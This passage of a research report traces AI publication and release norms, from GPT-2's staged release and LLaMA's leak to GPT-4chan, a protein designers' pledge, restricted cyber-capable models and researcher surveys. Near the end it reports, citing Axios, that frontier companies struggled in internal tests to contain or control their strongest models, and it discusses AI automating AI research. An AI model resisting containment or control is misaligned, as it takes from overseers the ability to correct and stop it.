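Cost held back students more than companies, but Google removed much of that obstacle. It gave Leahy about $43,000 worth of free computing. Leahy had nearly given up for lack of powerful enough hardware when Google offered more. Google also supported the Brown students, who used about $500,000 worth of computing across ten attempts and found that the first model was the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone more patient could have trained such a model for under $10,000.

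According to Gokaslan, Google's cloud team wanted researchers to publish large models trained on its processors, which were then much easier to use for this than NVIDIA's. The team asked the students to release their model quietly, because Leahy's announcement had attracted too much attention. Gokaslan is describing Google's motives from outside, but the explanation is plausible, and the Grover and CTRL papers also acknowledge Google's help with computing. One part of a company can therefore undermine a norm that other parts observe. In January 2020 Google researchers announced a chatbot model with 2.6 billion parameters and withheld its weights, citing safety and bias.

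A delay like this lasts only until one group can build the model and wants to publish it, however many others hold back. OpenAI's claim that coordination was possible is most plausible for companies, which have reputations to protect and can review what their employees release. A doctoral student told Shevlane that a company can tell a researcher on $200,000 a year that following its norms is "the least you can do", while nobody has such authority over universities across many countries.

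Better communication might have gained more time. Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI was largely unable to find out how far other groups had got, and they recommend better channels between organisations. But OpenAI also missed at least one opportunity when Gokaslan and Cohen wrote to GPT-2's developers several times with technical questions and got no useful reply. Gokaslan and Cohen didn't tell OpenAI's policy staff about their plans, so nobody there could speak to them as Clark had spoken to Leahy. Wider access might have helped too, since both the Brown students and the Grover team built their own models after failing to get the access they wanted.

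### How researchers judged the experiment

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) collected opinions in August. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought the staged release had achieved little, because GPT-2 was so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Cohen argued that OpenAI had slowed research on countermeasures more than it had slowed replication.

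In Shevlane's interviews, researchers who opposed withholding models gave several reasons. The most senior researcher at a large company laboratory could not think of a model that would do more harm than good, reasoning that knowledge is beneficial in the end. A researcher in the United States called misuse "a policy problem" because only governments can stop it. A doctoral student in Canada expected their own work to be "pretty harmful" but carried on because they thought somebody else would do it otherwise.

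Shevlane replies to the senior researcher that a trained model is also a tool that people can use without understanding it. This is a fair point, and it matters for publication norms because a laboratory can explain its methods in a paper and still withhold the weights, as OpenAI did. The Canadian student's argument is harder to answer with the GPT-2 record. Others did replace what OpenAI withheld, but it took them six months, and the delay would have been shorter if more of them had reasoned as the student did.

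One researcher at a large academic laboratory disagreed with the critics. This researcher thought that colleagues who expected open access to produce good defences were engaged in "motivated reasoning", and pointed out that giving everyone early nuclear technology would not have produced a defence against nuclear weapons. Shevlane's thesis does not give the number of interviewees who held each view, and the interviews also covered later events, so the interviews are better evidence of how researchers reasoned than of how many supported OpenAI.

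Clark, by then at Anthropic, returned to the decision in 2024. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him comparing forecasting AI risks to trading shares, where people can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

### The Partnership on AI's project

OpenAI also tried to turn its experiment into a shared practice through the Partnership on AI, a non-profit of companies and other organisations. In March 2019 the two organisations held a dinner for researchers and managers to discuss whether companies should check for malicious uses before publishing research. The guests did not agree, but one of them, a leader at a major company laboratory who had recently designed its review process, left keen to consider adding such a check.

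That June the Partnership began a project on publication norms with OpenAI. Its staff wrote questions for researchers to ask themselves before publishing, such as why they might regret the decision a year later, and eventually posted them on its website.

Salesforce used the questions before it released CTRL. In its paper, the company described the consultation as a way to "diversify inputs to governance" and wrote that the Partnership's experts drew on values from across society. Shevlane found that the consultation was much narrower. Salesforce's researchers answered the questions privately with the company's ethics team and sent the Partnership a summary of their conclusions. They later told Shevlane that the answers were confidential. The Partnership's staff did not recommend releasing the model and did not consult its member organisations. They also had to sign non-disclosure agreements,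 and they asked Salesforce to make clear in the paper that it had consulted only them.

The researchers may have found the exercise useful, but outsiders cannot check whether it affected their decision. It was gaming if they mainly wanted to appear to have public approval, and at least minimal compliance if they answered the questions because responsible researchers were expected to.

The project continued in May 2020 with two workshops, which led to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020). Its six recommendations have had mixed results:

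- The institute wanted all conferences to require broader impact statements like those at NeurIPS. NeurIPS dropped its own requirement the following year, and ICML later adopted a short version with ready-made text.
- It wanted peer reviewers to consider risk and to demand more of riskier papers. The ethics reviews at NeurIPS, ICLR and the ACL venues come close to this.
- It wanted researchers to publish the results and social effects they expected before starting a project. The major machine learning conferences do not appear to have adopted this, though Stanford's review of grant proposals asks for something similar in private.
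- It also proposed expert panels or benchmarks to guide publication decisions, a network of peers to assess models, and extra pages for negative results. None of these seems to have become a general rule.

The project probably contributed little to the changes at NeurIPS, which had announced its impact statement in February 2020, three months before the workshops.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access to a model. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. OpenAI chose its own partners for GPT-2, so such a board would have made the partners' findings more independent. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that staged releases have no standard length, and that serious research on a model's social effects can take from several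 weeks to years.

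## Limits on releasing models and papers since 2022

OpenAI voluntarily delayed GPT-2 and hoped others would follow. Since 2022, people have tried to hold back models and papers in four other ways, which differ mainly in who can enforce them. Meta screened applicants before giving them a model's weights. Hundreds of researchers publicly condemned a colleague. Protein scientists signed a pledge about their own work. Companies delayed employees' papers or let only a few customers use a new model. Companies have enforced their limits most easily, because they own the computers and pay the researchers, but it is often hard to tell whether they are protecting the public or their business.

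### Six levels of access

Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2, later joined Hugging Face and sorted AI releases into six levels in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. The examples in the table show how developers first released each system.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most, look at samples the developer has chosen | DeepMind's Gopher |
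| Gradual or staged | Use weaker versions first | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Type requests into a website or app | ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | Connect their own programs to the model | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the model themselves | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Also examine the training data and code | BLOOM |

Developers of hosted, cloud and downloadable models can also gate access, which means deciding who can use the model. A gate is easiest to enforce if the model stays on the developer's computers, because the developer can watch for misuse and cancel a user's access. Solaiman considered gates around downloadable models technically unreliable, since an approved researcher can send the files to anyone, but still thought they made sharing harder. In 2022 the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer opened a hosted version.

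### Meta's gate around LLaMA

On 24 February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. In *Introducing LLaMA*, Meta (2023) said it wanted researchers who could not afford to train such models to be able to study their faults, including bias and false information. To prevent misuse, it limited the licence to noncommercial research and considered each application for the weights separately.

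Meta's restrictions on access to its large language model held for seven days. On 3 March, somebody posted a download link on the anonymous message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Someone proposed adding a link to the leaked files to Meta's GitHub page. Vaughan-Nichols (2023) reported in *Meta releases big new open source AI large language model* that Meta asked GitHub and Hugging Face to take copies down but eventually gave up.

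The leak doesn't show that approved researchers generally ignored Meta's terms, because a single recipient can defeat this kind of access restriction by sharing the files. Meta later reported more than 100,000 requests for access. After the leak, a company spokesperson defended the approach as a balance between "responsibility and openness". Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) reported that Meta would not give up open research because of the leak.

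Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now in "the worst place of all", still relatively closed to the public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. Researchers who respected the licence still had to apply for access, while anyone willing to ignore it could download the model at once.

### What researchers built with it

Ten days after the leak, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University published *Alpaca*, a chatbot built on the smallest LLaMA model. They trained it to follow instructions with 52,000 examples produced by one of OpenAI's models. The project cost less than $600. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's outputs 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

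Taori and colleagues published their data and training recipe but asked Meta for guidance before releasing the weights. Their public demonstration had a filter for harmful content and a watermark, a hidden pattern that helps others recognise text from the model. They later closed the demonstration because of hosting costs and weaknesses in the filter. Their compliance was substantive because they changed what they released, but it did little to keep the model from people who wanted it. Anyone with LLaMA's weights could follow the recipe in about three hours for less than $100. Taori and colleagues thought publishing the weights would add little risk.

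Vicuna is another chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA. FastChat, the project that distributes Vicuna, released only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's, "to comply with the LLaMA model license". Users had to get LLaMA's weights separately and add the differences to them. According to the instructions for one project built on Vicuna, readers could get the original weights by following Hugging Face's directions or from the internet.

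Vicuna's release is closest to minimal compliance. Its developers respected the licence for Meta's LLaMA by publishing only the differences between their weights and LLaMA's, but they knew, or could easily have known, that many users would combine these with a leaked copy of LLaMA. They can reasonably reply that they could not control where people got Meta's files and that the licence required nothing more of them.

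In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) tried to measure whether LLaMA led to more research. The study followed the GitHub activity of about 6,400 people who had worked on language models and about 4,800 who had contributed to projects outside AI. After LLaMA's release, activity in the first group rose by an estimated 40 to 140% relative to the second, depending on the method and the period. University researchers accounted for most of the increase in public code.

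Habibi is cautious about attributing the increase to LLaMA's release. The language model researchers were already becoming somewhat more active before it, OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March, and the study has no data on who used LLaMA. When Habibi counted only the weeks before GPT-4, the increase was smaller but still clear. The main estimates also leave out the first seven days after the release, so the increase comes entirely from the period after the leak. Approved access and leaked copies may both have contributed, and the data can't separate their effects.

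### Benefits and risks of open weights

Researchers outside the large companies have good reason to want model weights. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) notes that access to a model's internal workings lets them attack it more severely and interpret it more thoroughly than they could through a website. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) counts more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used models derived from LLaMA to test attacks, develop defences or study how models work. Several of the resulting tools were later useful for companies' closed models.

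That paper argues for a legal duty to release small models, so it presents LLaMA favourably, and a count of studies doesn't measure how much safer anyone became. Still, much of this work would have been impossible if outsiders could only send questions to the model. Open weights also let universities and small companies work on technology that a few firms would otherwise control.

In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. They acknowledged both benefits but worried that nobody can recall weights once they are public, whereas the developer of a hosted model can fix its faults and block people who abuse it. They also complained that LLaMA would write a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do.

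A fraudster needs little help to write one such note, but would benefit more from a program that can write ten thousand different ones. For a model of LLaMA's ability, the benefits to research are better documented than the harm, partly because fraudsters don't publish their work as researchers do. The comparison could be different for a much stronger model, since the risks grow with a model's abilities and no release can be undone.

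The senators asked whether Meta had assessed the risk of a leak and whether it would change its policies. They presumably wanted tighter limits on releases, but in July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for free, including for commercial use. Meta argued that seeing how others used its tools would help it improve them and fix vulnerabilities.

The leak had made the access restrictions on the first LLaMA nearly useless, but it did not force Meta to release a new model openly. Commercial motives probably mattered. Habibi quotes Zuckerberg as wanting to build generative AI into "every single one of our products" and expecting little revenue from LLaMA itself in the near term. A company in that position loses little by sharing a model and gains from other people's improvements.

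A company can have a commercial reason to oppose open release as well as to support it. Jack Clark, who had warned Connor Leahy about publishing a copy of GPT-2, was by then at Anthropic, which he had co-founded. Clark saw the spread of openly released models as "a kind of 'race to the bottom'" and thought Meta was using openness to stand out from its competitors. Anthropic sold access to a closed model, so it stood to lose customers if good models were free, though this doesn't make Clark wrong.

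### GPT-4chan

In June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained to imitate a 4chan board notorious for racism and sexism. He had no employer or funder to answer to for the project. Mellor (2022), in *'This breaches every principle of human research ethics'*, reported that ten bots running the model made 30,000 posts on the board over two days. Kilcher did not tell the board's users that they were talking to a program. He put the model's weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

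Hugging Face could limit access to the model but at first chose not to. Kilcher had contacted the company before the release, when its feature for gating models was not yet ready. According to *Decision to Post*, a discussion that KCramer opened on the model's page, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thought the bot experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". But after a long internal debate, staff had decided to host the model if Kilcher warned people about it and nobody could try it directly on the page. They thought researchers might use it to study hateful text and the weaknesses of existing tests.

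Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, objected that no ethics board would have approved the GPT-4chan experiment. She wanted people requesting access to the model to describe their research and sign an agreement, as they do for many medical datasets. Within days Hugging Face hurriedly released its gating feature and applied it to GPT-4chan, and soon afterwards disabled access altogether.

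By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times (The Gradient, 2022). One user posted a link to a full copy on the Internet Archive in the same discussion where others were asking for restrictions. As with the withdrawn datasets, copies remained available after access to the original ended.

Kilcher asked critics for "an actual, concrete instance of harm" that people could not already cause with other free models or a list of swear words. Nobody seems to have identified a particular victim, but a few days was too short a time to expect one, and anonymous abuse is hard to trace to the program that wrote it. The Gradient answered that the model at least saved work for anyone who wanted a hateful bot. When KCramer gave the model harmless text a few times, about three quarters of the replies were extreme, including a racial slur and a conspiracy theory about Jews.

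The model had some research value. The Gradient accepted that it could help people build programs to detect hate speech. It gave little weight to Kilcher's claim that the model was more truthful than GPT-3, because both did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice test behind that claim. Kilcher could have sent the weights only to researchers who asked, as he had offered to do with records of the bots' conversations.

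On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich, two Stanford professors, published a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. It had 360 signatures by 5 July. Signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most cited researchers, and Joelle Pineau, then a managing director at Meta AI. Thomas Dietterich, who had organised the *Nature Machine Intelligence* boycott, signed too, as did employees of OpenAI, Google and DeepMind.

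The signatories agreed on a fairly narrow criticism. Their statement mainly condemned Kilcher for secretly posting the model's output, and acknowledged that training a model on toxic speech could be reasonable, for example to detect it. People could sign it and still disagree about whether he should have published the weights. Signing also meant giving up little, because few of them would have wanted to run such an experiment.

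Some researchers disliked the use of a letter to criticise Kilcher. Dustin Tran of Google Brain opposed unrestricted deployment, but a letter against a single independent researcher seemed to him like "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* used the remark as its subheading. Tran had a point, since companies were releasing much more widely used systems and had lawyers and press officers to defend them. But Kilcher had a large audience, and an employer could not discipline him for work done on his own.

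Hugging Face had removed Kilcher's model before the letter, so the letter can't have caused the removal, but it may have discouraged imitators. A later developer put two new 4chan models on Hugging Face, trained on data that left out the board Kilcher had used, and wrote in *GPT4chan Series Release* that there had been no serious 4chan models for a long time. That gap would fit a norm against imitating Kilcher's model, but perhaps few people had wanted to imitate it in the first place.

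Two signatories do seem to have applied similar standards to their own work. Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto worked on Alpaca, which their team released nine months later with a filter, a watermark and an explanation of the risks.

### The protein designers' pledge

Protein designers use AI to invent molecules that do not occur in nature, such as medicines or vaccines. Some of the same tools might help design a toxin or alter a virus. After a meeting on AI safety in October 2023 at the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, scientists in the field drew up voluntary commitments. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024) reported that more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries had signed, promising to "refrain from research that is likely to cause overall harm". More than 170 leaders of research teams eventually signed, according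 to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*. They included the institute's director, David Baker, who won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Signatories made some specific promises, including to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and to report research practices that concern them. *Toward Managing AI Bio Risk* describes how they also promised to evaluate the risks of their AI models. According to The Decoder, they supported open access in general but accepted that developers should restrict systems with unresolved risks.

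The commitments cover only people who chose to sign, and colleagues' disapproval is the only way to enforce them. GeekWire noted that researchers at Google DeepMind, which developed the protein-structure program AlphaFold, were not among the early signatories. Google pointed to its own principles for AI instead.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* is the closest thing to a check on the pledge. The research group used language models to search for papers and extract details about 1,196 models released since about September 2024, nearly all for biology. It then manually checked every model that appeared to have safeguards, such as limits on access or the removal of dangerous sequences from training data.

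| Practice | Share of the 1,196 models |
|---|---|
| Any documented safeguard | 3.2% |
| Documented risk assessment before release | 2.5% |
| Tests for risky abilities | 2.3% |
| Publicly available weights | 23% |
| Publicly available code for running the model | 58% |

Over half of the models with safeguards are the leading companies' general-purpose language models, which Epoch AI included because people can use them for biology. Only 1.4% of the other models had any safeguards. The leading companies' models also account for 60% of the documented risk assessments, which leaves about a dozen for the more than 1,100 other models. About 3% of the 375 models in Epoch AI's earlier collection had safeguards, so there is no sign that safeguards have become common since the pledge.

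These figures don't show that signatories broke their promises. Epoch AI did not report how many of the models came from signatories' laboratories, and 170 team leaders probably produced only a minority of them. A team could also assess a model privately without mentioning the assessment in its paper. Above all, the signatories did not promise to put safeguards on everything. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) points out that biological tools differ in risk, and a program that checks the quality of laboratory data may need no safeguards.

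The scientists also saw the companies that make synthetic DNA as the main checkpoint against misuse, because a protein that exists only on a computer can't hurt anyone. This is a sensible reason to worry less about software if all suppliers screen their orders. But it does not explain the lack of risk assessments, because a team needs some kind of assessment to know whether its model should be public.

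Researchers could test the pledge properly. Epoch AI withholds its data on individual safeguards from the public but shares them with researchers who have a good reason to ask. They could use the data to identify the riskier models from signatories' laboratories and compare their safeguards with those of models from similar laboratories that did not sign. The promise about DNA orders would be an even better test because it leaves little room for interpretation, but laboratories would have to share their purchasing records.

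Signatories have at least continued the work. Experts met again in January 2025, and *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* lists the actions they recommended to scientists, policy staff and funding bodies. Funders could help enforce the commitments by making them a condition of grants, as Stanford did with its ethics review.

### Papers and models that companies hold back

Companies can refuse their researchers permission to publish a paper, so they don't need to persuade them to hold it back. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic now faced a six-month embargo. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing the 2017 Google paper on the transformer, the design behind most language models, under the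 new rules.

The motive seems to have been mainly commercial, since the researchers described an effort to protect Google's competitive advantage. One also told the newspaper that the company had blocked a paper that made its Gemini model look worse than OpenAI's GPT-4. A person close to DeepMind denied that it suppressed research on security flaws and said it gave affected companies time to fix the flaws before publication. If the account of the Gemini paper is right, however, the review process can also withhold information that would help people judge a model's safety.

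Some staff resented the change. One said that being unable to publish was "a career killer" for a researcher, and a former employee thought the company now cared more about products than about research for the public good. Seven people are too few to show what most of DeepMind's researchers thought, but their complaint makes sense in a field where papers are the main credential. It would apply equally to an embargo adopted for safety, since a researcher who waits six months to publish loses the same amount of credit whatever the reason.

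Companies have also become less willing to release models. Solaiman compared language models over time on a scale from closed to open release. Models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly towards the open end, while the strongest, especially those from large companies, were mostly closed. Companies may be acting out of caution or because they want to charge for access.

Habibi provides some evidence for separating commercial motives from caution. In a sample of 86 models, developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release a model openly for every 10 points by which it beat the best open model on a 100-point test. The model's own score made no difference once Habibi accounted for this lead. That fits a commercial motive well, because customers will pay for a model only if they can't get an equally good one free. It doesn't rule out caution, since a new model also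 adds less danger if an equally capable one is already public.

The limited releases of 2026 are more clearly connected to safety. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected organisations, including large technology companies and groups that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The same month, OpenAI offered a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted users.

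Anthropic and OpenAI had much more control over access than Meta did, because users never received the weights and the companies could cancel their access. The two companies also gave up some sales, at least for a time, which makes the safety explanation more convincing. But a restricted release attracts publicity and gives large customers a reason to sign up early. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason mattered.

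Axios (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, both companies had struggled to contain or control models far stronger than their public ones. Some insiders expected to solve the problem, while others thought training should stop. Employees were also debating whether future models should ever be released outside the company.

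The report is good evidence that the worry exists inside both companies, but it doesn't give the number of employees who share it, and we don't know how those who spoke to reporters differ from those who did not. Employees can argue, resign or sign a public letter on the pace of AI development, but the company decides what to release. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic responded that it might slow down or hold back.

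Anthropic also pointed out that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. Gated access and embargoes, like the other limits in this section, protect against misuse by outsiders, but they don't help when the developer itself can't control the model. A company that keeps a model internal loses revenue from customers, but it can still use the model for its own research, and its competitors can't study it.

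### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit what the model could do while still making it available to everyone. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). Moonshot released the model on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November.

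This counts as substantive compliance with a norm of reducing misuse, because the company changed the model itself and accepted a lower score. Safety is a plausible motive, although avoiding blame for an attack is also good for business. A few developers of biology models have done something similar. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left certain virus sequences out of its training data and still released it openly.

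The reduction was small compared with the model's overall progress. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33% on the same test, so people who downloaded the new one got much more hacking ability than before, even with the material removed. Epoch AI warns that similar safeguards in biology models do not guarantee that the models can't be used for harm once the weights are public. If someone finds a serious problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot can't withdraw the copies people already have.

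The restraint does not seem to have set Moonshot back much. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Other developers could therefore leave out the same kind of material without expecting to fall far behind. It is less clear that they would do so if it meant losing the lead.

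## What researchers say in surveys and interviews

In surveys, most machine learning researchers support reviewing risky work before publication and want the field to prioritize safety more. They are more divided about slowing AI development, and the little evidence on bans suggests researchers dislike them. Most of these surveys measured what researchers approve of, not what they would give up for it.

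### Reviewing research and sharing it

The most direct evidence on publication norms comes from a survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021). Of the 3,030 researchers invited, all of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. It ran from 16 September to 13 October 2019, when OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of GPT-2.

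The survey defined pre-publication review as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing work that has some chance of doing harm. The discussion would include the lead and senior authors and last at least an hour, and it could lead to a real decision, such as leaving out part of the research. Respondents said how much they agreed, "taking into account the cost", that companies, governments, universities and other institutions doing machine learning research "should practice pre-publication review".

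Of the 373 people whose answers Zhang and colleagues report, 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed. Another 19% somewhat disagreed, 14% strongly disagreed and 6% did not know. Support was higher among people who knew more about AI safety research or wanted it prioritized more.

In the same survey, each respondent answered the question "What is your view toward publicly sharing the following aspects of research" for three of seven aspects. On the scale, 3 meant that researchers are encouraged to share, 4 that they need a very strong reason not to, and 5 that they must share every time.

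| Part of the research | All | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of the methods | 4.81 | 4.81 | 4.80 |
| Results | 4.63 | 4.63 | 4.65 |
| Detailed methods | 4.52 | 4.47 | 4.53 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 | 4.35 | 4.06 |
| Code | 3.74 | 3.77 | 3.61 |
| Training data | 3.54 | 3.60 | 3.28 |
| Trained model | 3.46 | 3.54 | 3.05 |

Zhang and colleagues found that 84% of respondents chose "must be shared every time" for an outline of the methods, but only 22% chose it for a trained model. The largest gap between university and company researchers was half a point, on trained models, but they found no significant differences between the two groups.

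If 59% of researchers support review and 84% think the methods must always be public, at least 43% hold both views. These views can be consistent, because the review covers only work that might do harm and requires a discussion, which will often end in a decision to publish. Someone can think that researchers need a very strong reason to withhold code and also that colleagues should spend an hour checking whether such a reason exists. The two views conflict only when the idea itself is dangerous, because then even an outline of the methods could help someone misuse it.

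When OpenAI published its GPT-2 paper without the weights, it withheld the part that respondents felt least strongly about. Opinions on sharing trained models also varied by region. People who took their first degree in Asia rated it 4.04 on average, compared with 3.16 for those who studied in North America. The groups had only 45 and 34 people, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. It suggests that a norm of withholding weights would meet more opposition in some parts of the community than in others.

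A 59% majority supported having institutions review their own work through an hour's discussion among colleagues. That is a modest commitment, so the result does not imply that a majority would let outsiders block a paper. Researchers may not spend even an hour, since just under half of the NeurIPS authors in a small 2020 survey had spent less than that on their impact statements.

### Why researchers seldom look ahead

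For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American research universities. Nine worked mainly in AI or related areas, and all did applied research that could lead to products for the public. All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work throughout a project, but none did so proactively. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none.

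Most of the researchers thought about the consequences of their work when a form required it, such as a grant application or a conference's ethics statement. Several relied on their institutional review board to catch problems, which was a mistake because the US rules that govern these boards exclude effects on society at large from review.

Others thought their good intentions made harm unlikely, or that their prototypes were too far from real use to matter. Nearly all expected any serious misuse to come later, through somebody else's work, but none could say at what stage they should start looking for it. A new professor who did feel responsible also felt "so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it".

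Interviewees also blamed the pressure to publish. One described a tendency to move fast and not stop to think about consequences, because "I want to keep going". A full professor did not blame junior colleagues for having no time to think about these issues. The explanation is plausible, but also convenient for the people giving it. It explains why researchers skip the analysis better than it explains why they go ahead when the harm is obvious. One researcher had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, and accepted this because "that is kind of why they were funding us".

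The interviews also cover abandoned projects and rejected ideas, which counts of published papers leave out. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees had seen their work have unintended consequences, and three had ended a project or dropped an idea as a result. One doctoral student's supervisor had turned down an idea because people could misuse it. However, most of the restraint that interviewees described came after something had gone wrong.

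### Risk and the pace of development

The research group AI Impacts has run some of the largest surveys of the field. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their report, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), found that respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. They agreed more about safety research, and the share who wanted it prioritized more had grown since the first of these surveys in 2016, though only slightly since 2022.

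Researchers may well have become more willing to slow down over three years of rapid progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, meaning work on the most advanced systems. But "slowing or stopping" covers both a researcher who wants two months of extra testing before each release and one who wants the data centres switched off. We also can't infer a trend from two surveys unless similar people answered similar questions.

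*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". It also found that 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Someone who thinks a disaster is unlikely but worth preventing could reasonably hold both views. AI safety researchers disagreed strongly that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, while academics and engineers each averaged above 3.2.

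Only 17% of these experts agreed that safety work slows progress, which helps explain why safety research is so popular. A slowdown would, by definition, slow progress, so we shouldn't treat support for safety research as support for a slowdown.

In a 2022 survey of 327 members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 36% thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a later survey, in which the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential risk was not what worried these researchers most.

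The two results are compatible. A person can think a catastrophe plausible and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. Answers to an open question show what people think of first, while a question about nuclear war suggests the idea to them. The open question may better predict support for a slowdown, because people are more likely to make sacrifices over something already on their minds.

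Many researchers also doubt other people's fears about AI. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research. About 11% answered "almost entirely", 44% "to a large extent", and 16% "not much" or "hardly at all". A call for restraint may therefore persuade more researchers if it comes from their colleagues than from politicians or the public.

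### Bans, safeguards and who should decide

Researchers' answers about hypothetical AI that has experiences of its own, such as pain, suggest which kinds of limits they prefer. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports how about 250 AI researchers responded to each of several statements about building such AI. Averages are on a scale from −2 to 2, and a negative average means that respondents disagreed overall.

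| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Developers should implement safeguards now | 0.79 |
| Governments should pass regulation now | −0.09 |
| Developers should actively try to avoid building it | −0.38 |
| Governments should discourage it | −0.53 |
| Developers should never build it | −0.70 |
| Governments should ban it | −0.91 |

Respondents preferred measures that would let the work continue. Enthusiasm for the technology does not fully explain this preference, because on average they also disagreed slightly that governments should encourage it (−0.22). Researchers might view dangerous AI differently, since many may consider conscious machines impossible or harmless. Still, the preference is consistent with the support for pre-publication review, which adds a step to research without forbidding any of it.

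In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers how much they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Non-governmental scientific organisations and a hypothetical international research body similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory, both scored above 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, less than half the American public's score.

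Researchers rated OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft relatively well among companies, and rated Facebook lowest of the American ones. Those ratings are now seven years old and out of date. The preference for scientific bodies is more likely to have lasted, because it matches how the field already governs itself, but such bodies have little power over a company's unpublished models.

### Frontier companies and universities

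Surveys seldom separate researchers at frontier companies, the few that build the strongest models, from those in the rest of industry. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) separated them in their interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 people and spoke to 25 (14%) in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left one, and nine were at universities. The others worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits.

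The interviews were about AI that does AI research, which might speed up progress until people can no longer follow it. Twenty of the 25 interviewees considered this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to such systems and said their managers encouraged them to discuss the danger. Academics more often expected major obstacles, and one said anyone who raised the subject at a university might be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

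Company researchers said they had watched earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong. Sceptics replied that companies exaggerate because they have to impress investors. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to take jobs at frontier companies, so working there may not have changed their minds.

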